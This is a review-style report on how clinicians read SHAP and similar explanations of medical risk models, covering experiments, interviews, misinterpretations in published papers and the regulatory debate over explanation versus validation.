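The 80% for the list is more worrying, although the formats were not always wrong about the same patients. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. A SHAP chart showing the top five or ten inputs might have the same effect on a clinician looking for causes of a high score, but none of these experiments tested that.

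In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) tested increasing amounts of explanation on 28 clinicians involved in breast cancer diagnosis. Larger amounts did not always improve trust or performance.

### Making a judgement before seeing the AI

If clinicians anchor on the AI's answer, one remedy is to hide it until they have given their own. Xu and colleagues tested this by random assignment. In half of the procedures, called "human first", people answered, saw the AI's output and answered again. In the "AI first" version, people answered with the AI's help, then reconsidered after its output disappeared from the screen.

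Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the AI-first and human-first orders, for lay people or physicians. The share of deferential participants was higher with the AI first, by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people (not significant) and by 19 points among physicians who saw text. Xu and colleagues recommend asking for the human judgement first. This is an easy and sensible precaution, but its support comes mostly from their measure of deference, which is unreliable for physicians who were usually wrong anyway. In the AI-first order, participants also gave their final answers after the advice had disappeared, unlike in a hospital where the score stays on the screen.

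Having doctors make their own estimate first may also have a drawback. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. The physicians in Vienna always gave their own estimate first, and in 30% of cases they did not change it. Keeping the first estimate is good if the advice is wrong, but the participants in the ultrasound study, who also began with their own estimates, relied too little on a better model.

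### Showing how often the model is right for similar cases

A screen could also warn the clinician directly about the AI's reliability instead of listing reasons. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this on 272 US adults recruited online, who were not clinicians. Participants decided whether people in a census survey earned more than $80,000 a year, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. One group of participants saw how often the AI had been right about similar people. The researchers calculated this by training a second model to predict where the first one made mistakes and using it to sort the people in the survey into groups.

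| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and its overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Answer and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Answer and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. These groups made only one or two extra correct decisions out of 40, but they also did slightly better than the AI alone.

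*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), by the same team and one new co-author, presents the results of this study as guidance for physicians. Its abstract recommends showing accuracy on similar past cases and calls it especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support that. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that the extra figure was suitably low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. People who saw either figure followed the AI less often in the first four cases and more often in the other four. The difference between the two displays was not significant, and the ordinary confidence score had the higher average.

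The participants also had ten practice cases and learnt after every decision whether they had been right. Clinicians seldom get such quick and regular feedback, so they may not learn how far to trust the figure.

The idea is still promising for some biased models. In the Michigan trial, a line such as "right in 55% of patients over 80" would have shown clinicians that the model was unreliable for older patients, which the heat map over the bones did not, and they would not have needed to know how the model worked. The developer would need enough older patients with a confirmed diagnosis and would have to group them separately from younger patients. The display would not help with the asthma error in the older pneumonia model. That model was accurate under the usual care, so the display would have shown a high figure for patients with asthma even though it was dangerous to send them home.

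## Interviews, published studies and rules: how SHAP plots are read and used

Clinicians shown a SHAP chart in interviews tend to like it. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German heart professionals, 12 of them cardiologists, a prototype that warns when a patient with heart failure is about to get worse. Its model used seven blood values, and one patient's prediction came with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table of changes to the blood values that would have altered the prediction, and a short rule based on two of the values. Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first, and many praised its bars, colours and quick overview.

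Ten participants said the chart matched their own experience. One cardiologist, who had expected NT-proBNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases, to matter most, said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." But two senior cardiologists had checked the case and its explanations for plausibility before the interviews, so a match was likely. Each participant saw only one SHAP chart, so the interviews can't show whether they would have noticed a misleading one.

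Another cardiologist did not know what a SHAP value was, and several found the axis labels unclear until an interviewer explained them. Few asked for details. Haas and colleagues conclude that clinicians don't always need extensive technical instruction, which may be true for identifying the longest bar. But some answers suggest a deeper misunderstanding. When the interviewers asked what the chart showed about the prediction's accuracy, nine participants answered positively. A SHAP chart contains no information about accuracy, and a model that is usually wrong can produce a chart as neat as an accurate model's.

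One cardiologist would take the chart into account when dosing medication and would look for anaemia or iron deficiency. Looking for anaemia is reasonable, because a low haemoglobin deserves attention regardless of how the model uses it. But a bar in the chart shows an input's contribution to the model's prediction, not the effect of a treatment, so it doesn't justify changing a dose.

The participants noticed this danger more readily in the table of hypothetical changes, because it explicitly stated "if this value were higher, the risk would be lower". One cardiologist warned that the table might lead someone to give a transfusion to raise the haemoglobin, which would be the wrong step. The haemoglobin bar on the SHAP chart does not justify a transfusion either.

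### Ten doctors and fifty wrong predictions

Haas and colleagues asked for opinions about a single case. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to each review ten patients who had come to its emergency department with COVID-19. The models predicted whether a patient needed a hospital bed or could go home, and some predictions were wrong. For each patient, the doctors rated a SHAP chart, a decision tree and a Bayesian network (a model that links the inputs through probabilities), then said whether they agreed with the prediction.

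The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half were wrong. They must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions, even if they accepted every correct one. The thesis behind the study, Orłowska's *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI* (2024), gives each doctor's results. Two doctors agreed with all ten predictions, and the most sceptical agreed with seven. The fastest doctor finished the survey in six minutes, or 36 seconds per patient for three explanations and eight questions.

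The 86% may be a sign of over-reliance, as Bergomi and colleagues interpret it, but the doctors never judged a patient without the AI, so nobody knows how often they would have made the same decisions alone. The study counted a prediction as wrong when it differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic. Sessions in which two doctors thought aloud suggested that the patients with wrong predictions were harder to classify, so some were probably borderline. The five right predictions always came first, which could have built trust before the errors began.

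The study can't show that SHAP caused the agreement either, because the doctors gave their verdict only after seeing all three explanations. The two doctors who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds reading the SHAP chart and more than 30 on the decision tree. Bergomi and colleagues consider SHAP the easiest of the three to use and warn that this ease may encourage over-reliance.

### Conflicting reasons for the same alarm

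A doctor who sees only one explanation can't know that another method would have given different reasons. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care. Their prototype predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will set off the hospital's early-warning score. For each of two patients, the participants saw two lists of three main factors, produced by different explanation methods. For one patient, the first list began with the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while the second left it out. For the other, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

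The conflict did not worry most of them. Six participants said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and three said that different reasons could lead to the same decision. A senior nurse would take an alarm seriously even if its explanation was poor, and then work out what was wrong with the patient.

This is sensible for an alarm, because staff respond by examining the patient, whatever the reasons for the alarm. It would be less safe if staff used the lists to choose a treatment and one list pointed to blood pressure while the other pointed to breathing. One senior doctor said they would trust such a tool to show which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose.

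Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians may tolerate some disagreement between explanations as long as the prediction is accurate. All the alerts in their scenarios were accurate by design. Staff on a ward don't yet know whether an alert is accurate, and conflicting explanations would do little to help them find out.

Twelve of the 14 participants said they trust a tool more when its output fits their own thinking. One senior doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth".

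### Why a plausible chart proves little

Researchers often judge explanations by comparing them with the medical literature. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of AI for heart disease, almost half of which did not evaluate their explanations. Most of the others compared them with the literature, and only 11% asked healthcare professionals. *Trustworthy Chronic Disease Risk Prediction For Self-Directed Preventive Care* (2025), for example, uses SHAP to find the three most influential inputs for each disease. It then looks in the literature for evidence that these inputs correlate with the disease, aiming to show that the models are trustworthy.

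Bad models can pass this test too. Age is an established risk factor for most chronic diseases, so a model that relies on age will usually match the literature. The biased model in the Michigan trial, which predicted pneumonia from age alone, would have passed.

A made-up example shows how little a doctor learns from a plausible chart. Suppose a model is right for 80% of patients, and its charts look plausible for 95% of the right predictions and 85% of the wrong ones. After seeing a plausible chart, the doctor should raise the probability that the prediction is right from 80% to only 82%. An implausible chart should lower it to 57%, which is a good reason to check the prediction again.

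*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar et al., 2025) describes a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction. A neural network classed a patient as at high risk of a heart attack, with 97% confidence. The LIME explanation listed an age over 75, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease, a previous stroke and a high weight. These reasons are clinically valid, but the patient's label in the data was low-risk.

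Judging explanations by plausibility can also lead people to reject correct ones. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia looked wrong to doctors, but it correctly described both the model and the data.

Some technical tests are even weaker. Bergomi and colleagues report that SHAP had "perfect fidelity" because its result agreed with the model's prediction for all 50 patients. By design, the average prediction and a patient's SHAP values add up to the model's prediction, so SHAP could hardly have failed this test. In the kidney example, the interventional and conditional charts would both score 100%, although they divide the credit between creatinine and urea quite differently.

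### How medical papers present SHAP

*The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* (Caterson, Lewin and Williamson, 2024) reviewed 76 studies that explained models of patient records, 63 of which used SHAP. Most of the 76 emphasised explanations as an aid to causal reasoning, especially about COVID-19 when doctors still knew little about the disease. Caterson and colleagues found that the studies did too little to critically appraise whether the explanations were valid or robust. Their review also makes an error that could mislead someone reading a SHAP chart. It says a patient's SHAP values add up to the prediction, but they add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction.

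Medical papers often omit dependence plots, which show how an input's SHAP value changes with the input itself. *CLE-SH* (2024), which presents software for reporting SHAP results, found that 81.8% of the medical papers it examined had none. Without these plots, a reader may learn that lactate ranks first but not at what level it starts to raise the predicted risk. Only one paper applied statistics to the SHAP values, and not to validate them. More statistical testing would help separate patterns from noise, but it would not make a causal reading safe, because with enough patients the negative value for asthma would pass any significance test.

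In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. About 42.5% mistakenly treated the explanations, which describe the model, as evidence about relationships in the data. The share in medicine could be higher or lower. In simulations with known relationships, correlation between inputs was the main cause of wrong conclusions, and even accurate models could have misleading explanations. Explanations were more reliable when equally accurate models agreed about which inputs mattered. Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them.

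Medical papers contain the same kinds of error. *Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States* acknowledges that obesity, hypertension, inactivity and diabetes may be highly correlated, but calls its ranking of risk factors "invulnerable to possible multicollinearity" because SHAP averages over every order of adding the inputs. Averaging does not solve the problem because, as in the kidney example, the credit still depends on which of the correlated inputs the model happened to learn from.

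*Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* says that an earlier SHAP analysis revealed a "dose-effect relationship" between heavy metals and coronary heart disease. That phrase suggests that changing the exposure changes the risk, but a SHAP analysis shows only how the model's prediction varies with the measured level. Smokers take in cadmium from tobacco and also have more heart disease, so a model could associate cadmium with heart disease even if cadmium did no harm.

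Other papers interpret SHAP more carefully. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of a severe gallbladder disease, discusses a study in which 87.7% of patients with the disease had low potassium or sodium, compared with 48.1% of the others. SHAP ranked these low values as an important predictor. The review says that AI has not "discovered" a new risk factor, because the low values could reflect how ill the patients were, their treatment, or when staff took the blood. A surgeon who assumed that the low values caused the disease might expect a potassium infusion to protect the gallbladder.

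*Modeling Factors Associated with Smoking Dependence Severity Using Binary Classification-Based Machine Learning* warns against giving even the sign of a SHAP value a physiological meaning, because several of its inputs are calculated from others. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* similarly warns that SHAP may divide credit arbitrarily between creatinine and eGFR, an estimate of kidney function that laboratories usually calculate from creatinine. *Prevalence and a LASSO-derived prediction model for screening-positive mild cognitive impairment* states that SHAP values do not imply causality.

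These warnings may not reach the people who use the models. *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk* strictly distinguishes associations from plausible causes in its methods section, but a doctor can use an online calculator without reading the paper behind it.

Turning the chart into a conversation may make the problem worse. *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support* (Zhang, Bae and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot that explains predictions of cannabis intoxication. It draws on SHAP, causal analysis and hypothetical changes to the inputs, and adapts its tone to the emotions it detects in the user's face and messages. According to the abstract, the explanations "revealed the causal reasoning behind model predictions". In a test with 33 people, participants trusted the chatbot significantly more than a plainer version. Only four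 were clinicians or medical experts, and 20 were students in fields such as engineering and psychology.

Both versions of the chatbot used SHAP plots and causal diagrams to explain a prediction model. The main additions were emotion recognition and a language model trained on empathetic conversations, so the gain in trust is not evidence that the predictions or the reasons given for them were better. Users can be right to feel confused by a chart that makes no sense, and a chatbot that detects and soothes their confusion might remove their best warning that something is wrong.

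### From papers to hospitals

Far more researchers have calculated SHAP values than have studied what happens when clinicians use them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of sepsis models, found explanation methods in 64 studies, most often SHAP. These explanations usually ranked inputs over the whole cohort, and few studies linked them to treatment decisions, clinicians' behaviour or routine use. In kidney disease research, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found explanations in only 16 of 169 studies. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) also reports little systematic analysis of how explanations affect real clinical decisions.

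The Sepsis ImmunoScore, an authorised product, includes a SHAP list for each patient, but many AI systems in use give no explanations. Haas and colleagues cite a survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals in which only 27.5% received explanations from the AI systems they routinely used.

The best-known cases of biased medical models are not examples of harm from a SHAP chart. Researchers noticed the asthma error before anyone used the pneumonia model on patients. The cost-based program affected patients, but through its scores. To attribute an injury to a chart, investigators would have to know what was on the screen, whether the clinician looked at it, and what the clinician would otherwise have done. An ordinary patient record would rarely show all three.

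### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical ones, to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. It also requires human oversight of these systems, but it does not prescribe SHAP or any other method. Bergomi and colleagues overstate the law when they write that it will require every AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users. An amendment has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

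Haas and colleagues point out that developers generally need certification before they can test a system in live practice, but must show that the system is transparent before it can be certified. The best evidence of how clinicians interpret an explanation would come from live use, which the rules restrict.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software in the United States is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This gives developers a reason to show how their software reaches them. A clinician can't review much with a SHAP chart without knowing which patients form the comparison group and which inputs are standing in for each other, even if the chart seems to show the basis for a recommendation.

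Alattal and colleagues report the discussions of a working group of clinicians, regulators and data scientists convened by the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA. Over four workshops, the group examined three models that predicted heart attacks in 10,000 synthetic patient records. It used LIME to explain individual predictions, so its findings apply to SHAP only indirectly. The data scientists had found LIME's bar charts simple, but the clinicians said the charts would take too long to interpret in a busy clinic. The German cardiologists said nearly the opposite about SHAP's bars, perhaps partly because their model had seven familiar inputs instead of 22.

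The regulators noticed that the three models had different top-five inputs, and concluded that developers should compare several models before choosing one and check with clinicians that the important inputs fit medical knowledge. The advice is reasonable, but the comparison was flawed because the regulators used a different measure of importance for each model. Age came first in the random forest and second in the neural network, but was missing from the top five of the logistic regression, which they had ranked by odds ratios. If age entered that model in years, its odds ratio described the effect of one extra year, while the ratio for angina compared patients with and without it, so age could matter a great deal and still rank low.

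In a pilot study that followed, eight other clinicians each assessed ten synthetic patients before and after seeing the neural network's output. Alattal and colleagues report that trust and diagnostic accuracy rose overall with explanations of individual predictions, while over-reliance remained a safety concern. The clinicians saw the prediction, its confidence and the explanation together, so the explanation may have added nothing. Their initial majority view was right for six of the ten patients and the network was right for eight, so copying the network would have improved on the majority view without any explanation.

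The regulators preferred simpler models when they perform about as well as complex ones. In this test the choice was easy, because the neural network had a lower AUC (0.80) than logistic regression (0.90) or the random forest (0.96).

### Explanation or validation

Supporters of mandatory explanations argue that doctors remain responsible for their decisions and can't justify a recommendation they don't understand. Explanations may also expose a fault that nobody thought to test for. Alattal and colleagues similarly argue that developers can't write down every requirement for a safe medical model in advance, but that experts who see which inputs the model relies on may recognise that the model fails to meet one.

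In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue against requiring explanations. They think explanations can help developers look for faults, but that current methods are unlikely to show whether a particular patient's prediction deserves trust. They recommend rigorous validation, both on the developers' own data and elsewhere, as a more direct way to establish that a model is safe. Doctors already rely on similar evidence when they prescribe drugs that work in trials but whose mechanisms nobody fully understands.

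In experiments on treatment and diagnosis, lists of important inputs have not reliably helped clinicians to reject bad advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that clinicians found explanations useful in 20 of 22 assessments. But these were largely ratings of perceived usefulness, which did not predict doctors' behaviour in the sepsis experiments.

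Validation also has a weakness, because it measures only how well a model predicts the outcome its developers chose. The pneumonia model would have predicted deaths accurately at any hospital that sent patients with asthma to intensive care, and the cost-based program predicted costs accurately. Doctors who examined the asthma rule found a problem that accuracy figures could not reveal. This is a good reason to examine how a model makes its predictions before a hospital adopts it, but a much weaker reason to show every clinician a chart with every score.

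Another reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is to avoid models that need a separate explanation. Bergomi and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly. Haas and colleagues also recommend such models where feasible, and note that additive models can be about as accurate as more complex ones. A readable model removes doubts about whether the explanation is faithful, but the other problems remain. The two kidney models were linear and still relied on different tests, and a readable model of pneumonia also learnt the asthma error.

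*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of both sides, finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The distinction makes sense because a doctor who examines the patient has evidence that doesn't come from the model, although this gives less protection when the doctor has only 36 seconds.

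A requirement to test explanations would be more useful than a requirement to display them. The FDA's order on the ImmunoScore already partly does this by requiring an assessment of whether the intended users interpret the results correctly. For a SHAP chart, assessors could show doctors a long bar for low haemoglobin and ask whether it is a reason to give a transfusion.
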